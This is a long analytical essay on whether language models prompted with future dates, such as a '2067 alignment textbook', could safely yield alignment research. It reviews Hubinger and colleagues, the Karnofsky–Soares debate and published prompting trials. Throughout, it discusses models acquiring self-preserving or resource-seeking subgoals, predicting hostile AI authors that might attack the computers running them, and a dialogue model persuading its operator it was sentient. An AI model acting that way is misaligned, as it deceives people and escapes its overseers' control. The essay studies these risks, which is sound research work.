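A model asked to predict what will appear on the Alignment Forum tomorrow cannot represent the whole world, so it has to work out which parts matter and use its limited computation on those. Hubinger and colleagues concede that probably every competent predictor will need some planning or optimisation to do this. The simple version of the claim that a predictor can have ability without agency is therefore false, because even a pure predictor would pursue good predictions by choosing how to use its computation.

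They think this can be made safe as long as the optimisation stays inside the model, and they describe two ways it might not. First, a model might search for a program that solves part of its problem and then run one with harmful goals. A well-meaning agent would take care to avoid this because it would regard the result as bad, but a predictor has no preference either way. They suggest having the model inspect its own searches. If running a dangerous search is easier than inspecting one, developers could have the model reason in many small written steps, none powerful enough to contain such a search. Either remedy works only if the model's abilities develop in the right order.

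Second, a model might start treating the rest of the world as another resource for making predictions. To avoid this, it has to draw the boundary between itself and everything else in the right place. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that behavioural tests could reveal a misplaced boundary, at least without deceiving the model about its situation. They hope that the right boundary is the more natural one for a model to learn, or that researchers can find it by looking inside the model.

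Agents may also use their computation better than pure predictors, which creates pressure to abandon pure prediction. Training scores a predictor on every token, so it spends some of its capacity on choices of synonym and formatting that don't matter to the research. Hubinger and colleagues consider this minor, since a prompt can fix the format and the voice, but they are more worried about written reasoning. A model that predicts a human researcher will break a problem into the steps a human would use, though the model may be better at different steps. The user could ask the predicted researcher to plan around an AI's strengths, but that request would be evidence that AIs exist in the researcher's world, which would raise the risk of predicting an AI author.

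Developers can avoid this by directly rewarding the model for reasoning that leads to correct answers, a form of reinforcement learning that has become much more important since 2023. It is unclear whether the resulting model is still a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible but uncertain that training on human ratings merely conditions the model to predict a particular helpful character. The training might instead remove everything about that character except its ability to pursue goals. To prevent this, they suggest mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training, so that the model has to stay good at prediction in general. Bereska and Gavves are more pessimistic, and treat training on human ratings as building an agent on top of the simulator.

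### The exchange between Karnofsky and Soares

The most detailed published argument about whether prediction can safely produce research ability is between Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group. In late 2022 Soares commented on a draft of Karnofsky's, and he later published his notes as *Truth and Advantage* (2023). The two then had a long exchange on Slack, which Karnofsky summarised, with Soares's corrections, in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

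They agreed that a powerful AI is dangerous if it has two properties. The first is that it pursues things that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and avoiding being switched off, which writers on AI call convergent instrumental subgoals. The second is that it doesn't reliably avoid obviously unintended or dangerous actions, such as building a bioweapon.

Karnofsky proposed a deliberately mild way of building a research system. Developers would train a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3 to predict text, until it could do the work of today's best alignment researchers. They would then use a small amount of reinforcement learning, perhaps ten rounds, to get it to act exactly as one particular researcher would. Soares agreed that a fully faithful imitation would be safe, because the researcher is a decent person, but he and Karnofsky disagreed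 about whether training would produce one.

Soares asked what it takes to predict a researcher called Alice, who studies neural networks one neuron at a time. At first the model can rely on shallow patterns, such as Alice moving on to a new neuron after finishing the last one. Eventually it has to predict what she does when these patterns no longer apply, for example after she has decoded every neuron and must decide what to do with the results. Alice then reconsiders what she was trying to achieve, looks for a broader understanding and removes whatever is in her way. A model that learns these habits can continue her research, while one that doesn't will lose direction, perhaps decoding the first neuron again or writing pages that make no progress.

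According to Soares, the habits that make the model useful also make it dangerous. They work for almost any goal, and they would keep working after the model had gone beyond anything in its training data. They might lead it to reconsider its goals as well as its methods, and so end up with aims that neither Alice nor the developers would accept. He also thought the model would learn Alice's habits of pursuing goals much sooner than her decency, for several reasons:

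- Nearly everything people do gives examples of goal-seeking, while situations that really test somebody's decency are rarer.
- Alice's good behaviour fits almost any goal. Even a person who secretly wanted to fill the world with paperclips would gain little by murdering strangers for their money.
- Mistakes in goal-seeking tend to correct themselves, because the system notices that it is making no progress. Nothing similar corrects mistakes about decency once training is over.

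Karnofsky doubted both parts of this. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach a system to avoid obviously terrible actions, which is much easier than teaching it to fully share human values. More importantly, he thought an AI could do excellent alignment research while being dumb in many other ways and never reflecting in a way that changed its goals.

Both also gave rough numbers. If a procedure this cautious had at least a 20% chance of giving a safe and powerful system, Karnofsky would think developers might get lucky with more realistic methods. At 10% or less, he would think they needed a breakthrough. Soares was about 85% confident in his view, which leaves roughly 15%, between the two thresholds. Karnofsky remained unpersuaded, but he thought someone who examined the question in much more detail might reasonably become 70% confident in Soares's view.

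### Whether good research needs goals

Much of the discussion under *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* was about what researchers actually do. One commenter supported Soares by describing how he had spent several weeks trying to show that a certain distribution must take a particular form, then became convinced that it didn't. He had to ask why he had wanted the result and how else he could get what he needed. An AI with the same habit, given a task that turned out to be impossible, would look for another way to achieve its underlying goal. If that goal was only roughly the one its developers intended, it would tend to find loopholes. Still, the commenter gave the argument less weight than Soares did, because he thought researchers let go of wrong ideas fairly quickly and spend longer finding correct ones.

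Another commenter pointed out that most top scientists do not seem to have reflected deeply on their values, and that ordinary incremental science is a good default for an AI. Someone replied that some top scientists would be disastrous if given absolute power. Both may be right. Incremental science needs less of the behaviour that worries Soares, but the 2067 textbook is supposed to contain ideas that would otherwise take decades to develop, so writing it requires the kind of work for which his argument is strongest.

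A third objection was that large collections of simple learned rules were already doing some human-level intellectual work with no sign of long-term planning. A defender of Soares answered that Soares would expect current models to be harmless because they were not yet good enough at thinking. This answer makes his view hard to test, since any harmless model counts as too weak unless it does important research.

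One writer who had taught others that lightly tuned base models would stay safe later withdrew the claim for a similar reason. To get past an obstacle nobody has met before, a system has to choose actions based on their likely consequences. Today's models may be useful without doing this, but that is no evidence about a future model that can do research. Even if that model had been trained mainly on prediction, its ability to do research would show that it could pursue goals.

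A reader distinguished a system that pursues one fixed goal everywhere from one that takes its goals from its context. A predictor would be the second kind, working toward Alice's aims when the prompt is about Alice and toward somebody else's when it is not. The writer replied that this arrangement is unstable. A person who ignored money every Tuesday would be annoyed on Wednesday and try to change, and a system doing long projects would face similar pressure to make its goals consistent. But the person resents the lost money because they live through both days. A model that writes one chapter and then starts afresh with a new prompt may not face that pressure, so the reply seems to apply mainly to systems that run continuously and remember what they have done.

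Soares said his confidence came from an imagined game in which he proposed a way for the AI to misbehave after training, and an opponent named a training example that would have prevented it. Soares then proposed something subtler. He won if the opponent had to rely on exotic training data. The opponent won if Soares had to assume that the AI had learned unnatural concepts, or if the misbehaviour came so late that the AI had already done enough good to save the situation.

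One commenter played both sides of the game. In the attacker's first scenario, the AI killed researchers who were making AI more powerful, and the defender answered that the training data is full of objections to this. The attacker's last scenario was a biology company so bureaucratic that it could produce a lethal weapon without anybody feeling responsible. The defender could not name an example that ruled this out, but thought it absurd to predict that Alice, who spends her days interpreting neurons, would do such a thing. The commenter ended up somewhat closer to Karnofsky's view, though he or she admitted that an expert attacker might do better. Soares called the game tricky because both sides make everything up, so winning it is only weak evidence about real training.

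Karnofsky proposed a result that should move Soares closer to his position. An AI trained much like the models of early 2023 would become, in effect, the main contributor to a paper roughly as impressive as the weaker items on a list of recent alignment work, while still seeming silly in other ways and without any disaster following. Karnofsky would move toward Soares's position if AIs were often producing papers as interesting as an average one in *Science* or *Nature* but nothing comparable in alignment. Soares was less hopeful of a clear signal because he considered much celebrated alignment work hopeless. The test has also become harder to run because developers now use far more reinforcement learning than Karnofsky's ten rounds, so a good paper from a current system is weak evidence of what prediction alone can do.

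A reviewer returned to the exchange after the success of o1 and o3, two OpenAI models that relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and concluded that neither side had a decisive case. Karnofsky's hopes seemed to the reviewer to depend on the imitation being imperfect. If Alice would take drastic action in some extreme situation, an accurate imitation of her would do the same, and her past behavior is reassuring only because she has never been in that situation. An accurate imitation may therefore be unsafe and a poor one useless, and it is uncertain whether an imitation of intermediate accuracy could be both safe and useful.

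### The author's aims and the reader's actions

The author a language model predicts has goals even when the model has none. Choosing a human author, as the 2023 paper advises, removes some of the danger, but people differ in what they would do with power, and the reviewer thought plenty would abuse unlimited power catastrophically. Karnofsky suggested that a trustworthy researcher who thought a hundred times faster would be safe. A commenter disagreed, because such a person could reflect for a very long time and might reach strange conclusions.

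The goals of a predicted textbook's author matter only through what readers do. Alexander gives the example of a user who asks for the best way to obtain paperclips. The model might have to work out what a perfect paperclip maximiser would do, and its answer might be a program that would turn the AI into one, but only if the user ran it. Bereska and Gavves mention a real case in which a dialogue model asked for help and persuaded its operator that it was sentient, which could happen whether or not anything in the model intended it.

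Adding a program that acts on the text changes the situation much more. Suppose the program asks the model what Alice would type next, runs the command, shows the model the result and asks again. Every output is still a prediction, but Alice's predicted goals now determine what happens on real computers. Under the definition of agency used here, the whole system is an agent, even if the model alone would not be. The proposal's safety therefore depends partly on having people, rather than programs, act on the text. That is easier when the model writes a finished textbook than when it simulates a colleague who needs to run experiments.

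Readers' actions can also make a prediction come true, as in the market crash example. Hubinger and colleagues would like a model that ignores all such effects, but they found this hard even to define because predictions can have effects through many channels, including other AIs that try to guess what the model will write. The 2022 remedy of scoring the model only on existing text removes the reward for exploiting these effects, but it does not settle how the model will behave once people rely on its answers.

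### Scientist AI and other recent arguments

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a different way to separate intelligence from agency. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain observations, and another would use the theories to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. They intend it to help human scientists, including AI safety researchers, and to estimate whether an action proposed by another AI would cause harm.

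Scientist AI resembles the predictor that the proposal needs, but Bengio and colleagues deliberately avoid having it imitate people, because an imitator can copy a person's goals and lies. Their system is supposed to treat a written sentence as evidence of what somebody said, not as a fact. It would therefore not write Yudkowsky's 2067 textbook. A researcher could instead ask it how likely a particular alignment method is to work, which is closer to what the user of a future-dated prompt wants to know, but the researcher would still need a method to ask about. If Soares is right that inventing good methods takes goal-directed thinking, a system that generates theories has the same problem as one that predicts Alice.

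Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, defended part of the case for imitation in his 2025 posts *Foom & Doom*. He argued that pretraining turns what a model observes people writing directly into what the model writes, so it can behave competently without choosing its behaviour for the consequences. But he did not expect language models to reach human-level general intelligence. He expected a later kind of AI to do that, one that learns more as the brain does and chooses actions by their results, and he expected it to be very hard to align. On this view, imitation is fairly safe but not capable enough to produce the research people want from it, such as the 2067 textbook.

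Even though no part of a system like Scientist AI has goals, a user can build an agent around it by asking which action would most probably bring about some result, carrying out the answer, and then asking again.

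## Whether predicting unwritten research means doing it

Soares took it for granted that a model cannot predict Alice's best work without learning to do it. The proposal's second claim is that a model can estimate what researchers will write in 2050 without solving the problems they will have solved. The objection is that predicting in detail a text that contains a new result requires doing whatever work is needed to find that result.

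The objection that predicting research requires doing it applies only to detailed predictions. Anyone can predict that a paper from 2050 will have an abstract and cite earlier papers. Someone who follows a field closely may be able to predict that researchers will settle a certain conjecture within ten years. Neither prediction contains the proof that the user of a future-dated prompt wants.

The philosopher Karl Popper used an older form of the objection against theories that claim to foresee the course of history. According to a summary published by Mises Wire, Popper held that history depends partly on the growth of knowledge, which no rational method can predict, because anyone who could predict future knowledge would already have it. A future-dated prompt is meant to produce future knowledge now, so his argument doesn't refute the proposal, but it does suggest that predicting a discovery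 in detail would mean making it.

Some simple arithmetic makes the objection more precise. Suppose a sampled text contains the correct result with probability p, and each sample costs C to generate and V to check. A user who keeps sampling until one passes the check pays (C + V)/p on average. This is one way of finding the result, so it can't be cheaper than the cheapest way there is. If W is the average cost of the cheapest way, for somebody who starts with everything the model learned in training, then

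(C + V)/p ≥ W, and therefore p ≤ (C + V)/W

If finding a result takes at least 10,000 hours of computing on average, whatever the method, and generating and checking a sample from a model takes one hour, then at most one sample in 10,000 can contain the result, because otherwise repeated sampling would find it sooner. So no model can reliably predict a result using much less computing than the most efficient method needs. However, that method may be much faster than the one people would have used, so a model might still reach in an hour something that would have taken a research group ten years.

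### Why prediction can be harder than writing

In a short 2023 post, Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He was answering people who thought a model trained on human writing could never become smarter than the humans who produced it. He imagined a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. To write a line, somebody picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them to get 8,633. The predictor sees 8,633 first and has to work out that 89 comes next. That is easy for small numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to do it when the primes have several hundred digits.

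Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to research. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and perhaps no human would have been smart enough to predict it. A person may spend a day writing an essay, while the model has to predict each token of it in a fixed number of steps, which he put at about 200 for GPT-4. Finally, he imagined a person making up a series of nonsense words, the last of which is "mongo". The person can say anything, but a mind that gave "mongo" a 20% chance, after hearing the earlier words and reading the person's social media history, would need to understand the person's thinking very well. It could also predict the person's mistakes without being prone to them.

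A commenter added that the order of the text matters, because many documents state an outcome before the events that led to it. If chess records name the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could play better than any human when given a prompt that says which side wins. Research papers also put results first, with the abstract before the argument and a theorem before its proof. A researcher can write the abstract last, but a model that generates the paper from the beginning has to state the result before writing any of the reasoning behind it.

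Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that such models are best thought of as predictors and would become much smarter than people in the limit. But he pointed out that the training task doesn't settle whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. He suggested asking a model directly how a news story will turn out, and comparing its answers with those it gives when asked to predict a person reasoning step by step about the same question. If predicting the person gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people.

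Christiano thought each request would do better in some ways. The direct request benefits from the great deal a model has learned about news stories that no person could put into words. But he expected copying human steps to be more useful for most economically valuable tasks, and he expected AI to transform the world well before models reached the point where copying no longer helped.

A model does the research whether it roughly follows Alice's steps or uses methods of its own. The difference matters more for safety, because people can read and judge a chain of human steps much more easily than the network's internal computation.

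Christiano also doubted that we can infer much about what a model will learn from the difficulty of its training task. He gave the example of a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which is in some sense much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted move still wins a third of the time, and that is no measure of the player's intelligence.

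Another critic made a similar point about limited resources. People also try to predict what they will see and hear, and doing so perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet. Neither people nor models come close to perfection, so what matters is how they use their limited resources. A model would probably put little effort into predicting someone's nonsense words, just as people gain nothing by trying to predict lottery numbers. It would predict systematic mistakes by reproducing whatever causes them, and it could not predict random ones. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being as smart as a human is not enough to solve the prediction task. The critic accepted that conclusion but still thought the post's reasoning was faulty.

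A later reviewer objected to Yudkowsky's claim, in the title, that GPT models are predictors, not imitators. The reviewer argued that the post shows only that these models are trained on a prediction task, and that a model could do well at such a task by imitating. The criticism seems right. The prime number example shows that training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but not that any model has gone beyond that level. The post is mostly about training incentives, while the proposal depends on how a trained model behaves.

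### Combining what people have already written

How much work a prediction takes depends on where the new result comes from. Some research combines published work, and some draws conclusions from known facts through long reasoning. Other research reports facts that nobody could know without an experiment. Most papers do more than one of these.

Predictive models are best placed to produce research that combines existing ideas in new ways. A comment on the post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* notes that human experts specialise, so a system that matched every expert in their own field would be far more capable than any one person. For example, a model may have read both the ecology and alignment literatures, so it might find that a statistical method from ecology solves an alignment problem even if no researcher reads both.

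Most of the effort lies in choosing which method to try on which problem. With 10,000 published methods and 10,000 open problems there are 100 million pairs, nearly all of them useless. A predictor can narrow the list by estimating which pairs researchers would try, but this favours pairs they would soon have found anyway. The most valuable pairs may be ones that no researcher was likely to think of, and an accurate predictor gives these a low probability.

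Research that draws only on existing ideas and results hardly needs a future date in the prompt, because a well-read researcher could write the paper this week. Such a paper would be fairly ordinary, so the model also has less reason to suspect that an AI wrote it. Treutlein's modest plan, in which a model drafts and criticises posts for researchers, relies mostly on this kind of research.

Another comment on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests that a model can also outperform the people it learned from by averaging out their mistakes. The commenter's example is Maia, a family of chess programs, each trained to predict the moves of players at one skill level. As far as the commenter knew, the weaker versions play much better than the players they learned from.

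Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and 20% choose each of three worse moves. A program that always plays the most common move will play the best one, though most of the players don't. The same effect would help a model avoid mistakes that individual researchers make, but only where the best answer is also the most common one. On an unsolved problem, the most common answer is usually wrong or incomplete.

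### Conclusions that need long reasoning

A mathematical proof requires no new observations. It only requires someone to put together what is already available in the right order. In principle, a model can therefore produce one if it does enough reasoning, and the user can make up for some of the model's lack of ability by sampling many times.

Suppose one in 200 sampled proofs is valid and a computer program reliably checks each one. A thousand samples contain five valid proofs on average, and the chance that they contain none is (199/200)^1000, or about 0.7%. The program discards the invalid ones, so no person has to read them.

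The method gets worse quickly as proofs get longer. If a proof has ten hard steps and the model gets each one right 59% of the time, about one sample in 200 is valid, since 0.59^10 ≈ 0.005. With twenty such steps, only about one in 38,000 is valid, and a thousand samples have roughly a 2.6% chance of including a valid proof.

If the proof checker could approve each step separately, the model would need about 1.7 attempts per step, or 34 for all twenty. But the checker confirms only that a step follows from the ones before it, not that it leads toward the theorem, so the actual number of attempts lies somewhere between 34 and the number needed when only the complete proof can be checked.

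The checker matters as much as the model. If it wrongly passes 1% of the invalid proofs, it accepts about ten of them along with the five valid ones, so only a third of the accepted proofs are valid. Reviewers of an alignment proposal would probably make mistakes more often than that. Taking the answer that most samples agree on doesn't help, because the majority is wrong when only one sample in 200 is right.

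Hubinger and colleagues considered both remedies for a different reason, that some samples might be predictions of what a hostile AI would write. Requiring a machine-checkable proof might make such samples harmless, but they thought this would probably not be enough, because checking programs have flaws and people would probably read the results eventually. Taking the majority view of many samples would help only if no single hostile sample could do damage, for example by attacking the computers that run the model.

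The problems whose solutions are easiest to check may also be less useful to solve. In the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky said he was fine with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, before the world ended, but much less comfortable with an AI that could design nanomachinery for protein-built factories to produce. He called these different orders of problem, and thought it was no coincidence that only the nanomachinery offered a way to change the world's situation decisively. A program can check a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but somebody has to build a nanomachine to be sure it works.

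### Facts that only an experiment reveals

Suppose researchers plan an experiment, and the best estimate from everything known beforehand gives it a 70% chance of success. A user asks a model that makes this estimate to write the paper reporting the result. The model samples an outcome in proportion to its probability, as it does with any other text. About 70% of the sampled papers therefore report success, with tables and error bars that the model made up.

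The real outcome doesn't depend on what the model sampled. The two agree if both are successes or both are failures, which happens with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A user who simply asks which outcome is more likely hears "success" and is right 70% of the time. The gap between the two methods depends on how confident the model is:

| Model's estimate of success | Sampled paper matches reality | Best guess matches reality |
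|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% |

Asking the model for the probability of success is better still, since the user then knows how much to trust the guess. A finished paper omits this probability and confidently reports a single outcome. The user could recover the probability by sampling a hundred papers and counting the successes, but this only returns the model's existing estimate, so reading the papers adds nothing about the outcome for someone who already has that estimate.

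Even the share of generated papers that report success can mislead, because researchers publish successes more often than failures. Suppose an experiment has a 70% chance of success, and researchers publish 90% of successes and 30% of failures. Then 63% of such experiments end as published successes and 9% as published failures, so successes make up 87.5% of the published papers. A model that predicted papers accurately would reproduce that share, and the user would mistake a 70% chance of success for an 87.5% chance.

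The errors also accumulate, because researchers choose each experiment based on earlier results. If a line of work depends on ten independent experiments of this kind, a sampled history matches all ten results about 0.4% of the time, and a series of best guesses does so about 2.8% of the time. A textbook dated 2067 would depend on far more than ten experiments. The model might still be right about many general points, but researchers would never make most of the particular findings it describes.

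A made-up result can still be worth testing. Yudkowsky has written about the "Textbook From The Future", which would list the simple methods that work. His example is the function that neural networks apply between layers. Most networks once used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that passed training signals badly through many layers. A much simpler function, which returns x if x is positive and zero otherwise, works far better, but the field took decades to discover, test and widely adopt it.

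A good enough model in 1990, asked for a textbook from 2020, might well have written down this function, because it is so simple. The reader could not have told from the text alone that it was better than the functions in other samples, but could have found out by training a few networks. Prediction is most useful for experimental questions like this one, where good candidates are hard to think of but easy to test.

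Experiments on AI systems are unusual because someone could in principle work out their results by calculation alone. The code, data and random numbers used in a training run determine its result. But nobody knows a general shortcut, and predicting the result in detail may take about as much computation as doing the run. Many of the most important alignment experiments also need systems that do not exist yet. To predict how a much larger model of 2035 behaves after some new kind of training, today's model would need a way to avoid a calculation larger than any it can do.

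### Why a prompt cannot add ability

A prompt changes which text the model tries to continue, but it doesn't change the network. Suppose the prompt says that the world's best mathematician compiled a list of large numbers and their prime factors. The model should then expect every line to be correct, but it still can't factor a 600-digit product of two large primes. It will write two numbers of about the right length instead. A prompt for a brilliant alignment paper can fail in the same way, and the failure is harder to detect because checking a paper is harder than multiplying two numbers.

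A prompt can still make a large difference, because models often perform below their ability. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems when it predicts a typical forum user and 60%, the most it can solve, when it predicts an expert. Adding an expert's name or a later date to the prompt might raise its score to 60%, but no prompt will raise it further.

Hubinger and colleagues advise against asking for more than a model can deliver, and they call the right level of request the capability elicitation frontier. They expect the methods that work at this frontier to change as models improve. At first any method is safe, because the model has no dangerous abilities to bring out. After that, careful conditioning may work up to the limit of what people could accomplish.

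A more hopeful comment on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests that a very advanced model, given an opening that introduces an extensively verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, might write a valid proof even if no human in its training data could have done so. The model would be extrapolating from human ability to an ability that might plausibly appear online later. This could happen, but the model would have to get the ability to find a valid proof from training, because the prompt would only give it a reason not to write a flawed one.

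One commenter on Treutlein's 2022 post *Training goals for large language models* was very pessimistic about using prompts to get an alignment textbook from a hundred years in the future. The commenter was impressed by the mathematical ability of Minerva, a Google model, but thought it succeeded because its training text contained many examples of good mathematical reasoning and few of bad reasoning. They argued that alignment has no similar body of text, because nobody has written billions of words solving the problem or its close relatives, and they thought it laughable to offer the Alignment Forum as a substitute.

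Treutlein agreed that prompting a model trained on human text would probably not produce the textbook. He was more optimistic about using models as assistants, but wrote that even this could fail if alignment progress depends on insights of genius, because the training data may contain too few of them for a model to learn to produce its own.

### What step-by-step reasoning adds

Asking a model to write out its reasoning can improve its performance without further training. Hubinger and colleagues give two explanations. Careful reasoning in the text is evidence that its author reasons well, so the model predicts what a better reasoner would write. Writing out the steps also splits one hard prediction into many easier ones, which lets the model use more computation.

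Factoring 8,633 shows the second effect. To name the smaller factor at once, the model has to do all the computation within a single prediction. If it writes out trial divisions by 2, 3, 5 and so on, each one is easy, and it reaches the answer at 89, the 24th prime. If each prediction allows 200 sequential steps, as Yudkowsky guesses, 5,000 tokens of written working allow up to a million. That is enough for many problems, but not for factoring a 600-digit number, where the list of trial divisions would be too long to write.

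Like any other sign of quality in a prompt, the first effect has the drawback of making the model more likely to predict an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues add that the user has to trust whichever reasoner the model predicts at each step.

Step-by-step reasoning also changes what the user should ask for. A finished paper leaves out most of the working, so a prompt that opens with the title page of a 2050 paper leads the model to write the result without the reasoning needed to find it. A researcher's private notebook would be better, but one dated 2050 would rely on 24 years of earlier results that the model would also need to work out. If the notebook starts today, the model can build on what people already know and continue for as long as the user can afford to run it. The future date then has almost no effect, and the user has a model that does research.

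Hubinger and colleagues also suggested asking a predictive model how to use predictive models safely. They thought people were more likely to solve this problem than all of alignment, so the model would be less likely to predict an AI author. But the model might predict researchers concluding that nobody knows a safe way to do it. The more progress real researchers make now, the more likely a model is to predict that they will succeed.

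### Why the research might still be worth having

A supporter of the proposal can accept that the model has to do the research and still want the results. Hubinger and colleagues describe their aim as extracting the outputs of long research processes, and they require the model to have the ability already. The benefit would then be that the research is faster and cheaper, as when an engineer uses a computer for a calculation that a person could do by hand.

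Supporters might not mind if the model has to do the research to predict it, because this could still save a lot of time. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, each of whom would write a million tokens of notes, drafts and messages a year. Over 25 years that comes to 25 billion tokens. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would need about eight years to produce them, and a thousand copies running in parallel would need about three days. These figures are invented, and they assume that the copies never have to wait for each other and that a researcher's thinking fits into the text.

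Experiments reduce the benefit a good deal. If the field would have spent a quarter of those 25 years waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up or run in parallel, the research would still take more than six years, however fast the model writes. The model could invent the results instead, but by the arithmetic above, they would often be wrong.

The reply also removes much of the 2067 textbook's appeal. The textbook was supposed to contain what future researchers had learned, but if the model has to work everything out, the textbook can be no better than the model's own ability allows. The supporter can no longer call the model safe on the grounds that it only estimates what others will write, so the question that Karnofsky and Soares left unsettled is open again.

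## What language models wrote when asked directly

Anyone with access to a language model can type in the title page of a future textbook and read the output, but few people have published the results. Most published trials are informal, often a single prompt with a single output, and the models are now years out of date.

### GPT-3 and GPT-J, 2020 and 2021

In 2020 a reader of the Alignment Forum gave a language model, almost certainly GPT-3, the opening of an imaginary series of posts. The opening promised to explain which ways of inspecting machine learning models the staff of OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considered most promising. The model continued with a fluent introduction and a reading list of three general articles, one of them from Wikipedia. It then gave three nearly identical definitions of "artificial intelligence". The reader cut the output off when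 a paragraph only restated the one before it. By then the model had not named any approach. This was the reader's first attempt, and later ones were worse.

That prompt carried no future date. The 2067 textbook prompt did, but the chapter names that a respondent got from GPT-J in 2021 may reflect the prompt more than the model. The prompt ends with "Chapter 1:", which could begin either a chapter or a table of contents, so a list of chapter titles is a reasonable continuation. The respondent did not post the list, so nobody can check whether the titles contained any idea that was new in 2021.

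### A full solution to the alignment problem, 2023

The best-documented trials are in the January 2023 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They mostly used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. When they gave it only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution, then recommended defining the system's goals and developing a framework for its behavior. They concluded that the model was predicting a paper that discusses what a solution might involve, which they thought was accurate for a paper with this title written at the time.

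Hubinger and colleagues then labelled the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). This time the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. It said the report would set out principles and strategies and then discuss their implications, but the published passage names none of the principles. They said this at least seemed to be the model's best attempt, though they could not tell whether it really was. The label changed what the document claimed but didn't improve the content, and if anything the earlier, evasive answer contained slightly more advice.

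Both outputs were first attempts, so Hubinger and colleagues did not pick them from a larger set. They also ran the model at zero temperature, which matters for how much one output can show. Temperature is a setting that changes how strongly the program favours likely tokens. If the model gives a token probability p, the program picks it with probability proportional to

p^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the program uses the model's own probabilities. At T = 0.5, a token with a 60% chance against a single rival with 40% comes up 69% of the time. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the likeliest token, and the same prompt gives the same text every time. A single output at zero temperature therefore cannot reveal a minority of serious attempts. If 5% of the model's continuations were real attempts at a solution, this method would probably never show one.

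Zero temperature was especially unsuitable for davinci, the base model from which the GPT-3 series came. Hubinger and colleagues tried some of the same prompts on it and struggled to get sensible text, because it mostly repeated itself or recited memorised passages. As far as they could tell, it also did not predict that a paper with that title would contain a solution. This is weak evidence about base models, which are the main subject of the proposal.

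Hubinger and colleagues removed the example with a future date because its effect "wasn't clearly real", and replaced it with the ARC example. Their footnote about the change gives neither the date they used nor the text that the model wrote. Adding either a date or an organisation's name to a bare title makes it look more like a real document. If the model makes a more serious attempt in both cases, the improvement may have nothing to do with the date being in the future.

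### Whether the model took the date seriously

The further tests were also informal. Hubinger and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5's text tended to read as if it were written now, even when they explicitly told the model otherwise. For example, it used "today" to mean the present rather than the future date in the prompt.

They also showed text-davinci-002, a slightly earlier model, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. The model often judged an article inauthentic if its date was after 2022, even when it had accepted the same article with an earlier date and the text contained no clues to the year. The effect did not grow steadily with the date, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when the date was 2100.

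It also missed obvious clues. It accepted an article about Democrats doing well in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, although the United States holds midterms only in even-numbered years, and a report of snow in New York dated July. The model was not checking the text against the date very carefully, so the difference between 2050 and 2100 may be noise. Hubinger and colleagues gave no counts and concluded only that they weakly believed GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction.

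Another weakness of the test is that "inauthentic" was the right answer. Nobody in 2022 could have had a newspaper article from 2050, so a model that understood the world perfectly would have rejected every such article. The result fits Treutlein's objection to typed dates, but it doesn't show that the model was unable to forecast.

### Base GPT-4

In November 2023 Janus, who wrote *Simulators*, described using the base version of GPT-4 in a forum thread called *impressions from base gpt 4*. OpenAI had given only a few researchers access to the model. Janus's notes don't include a future-dated prompt, but they are the most detailed published account of a strong base model doing alignment work.

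Janus found GPT-4 far better than its predecessors and "definitely useful" for alignment research while the field has no agreed framework. When given a description of GPT models and an imitation of Janus's voice, it arrived at the core ideas of *Simulators*, an essay published in 2022, after the September 2021 cutoff that OpenAI gave for GPT-4's training data. This may be the closest anyone has come to getting later alignment research out of an earlier model.

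The essay is still far from a successful test of the proposal. Janus had published related ideas about language models in 2021, and the prompt was about the same subject as the essay. Janus also chose the text, picking one of four 100-token continuations at each step and often continuing from a point partway through it. Each choice provides 2 bits of selection, in Wentworth's sense, so a text of 2,000 tokens takes 20 choices and is one of 4^20, or about a trillion, possible paths. A person who already knows the ideas can steer a model toward them without intending to. The same method would help much less with a 2067 textbook, because nobody would know which continuation was right.

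The notes also record that the model usually guessed that Janus was writing in 2020 or 2021. This fits van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that base models, including GPT-J, write as if the present were close to the end of their training data. Across 13 models, the year implied by verb tenses was off by 0.85 years on average. In one model, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 between two stages of training on different data. So by default the model writes as if from about the time its data ends, and a future date in the prompt has to overcome that.

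Second, Janus could steer earlier base models almost anywhere by choosing among continuations, but GPT-4 often did not go along with improbable details in the prompt. If the text became incoherent, GPT-4 sometimes wrote a complaint about the gibberish and ended the document. A commenter suggested that a model trained on more and better text makes more confident predictions and infers more from small clues. If so, better models may be less likely to continue a prompt as if it were written in 2067, because they would discount the improbable date.

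### Stories set in the future

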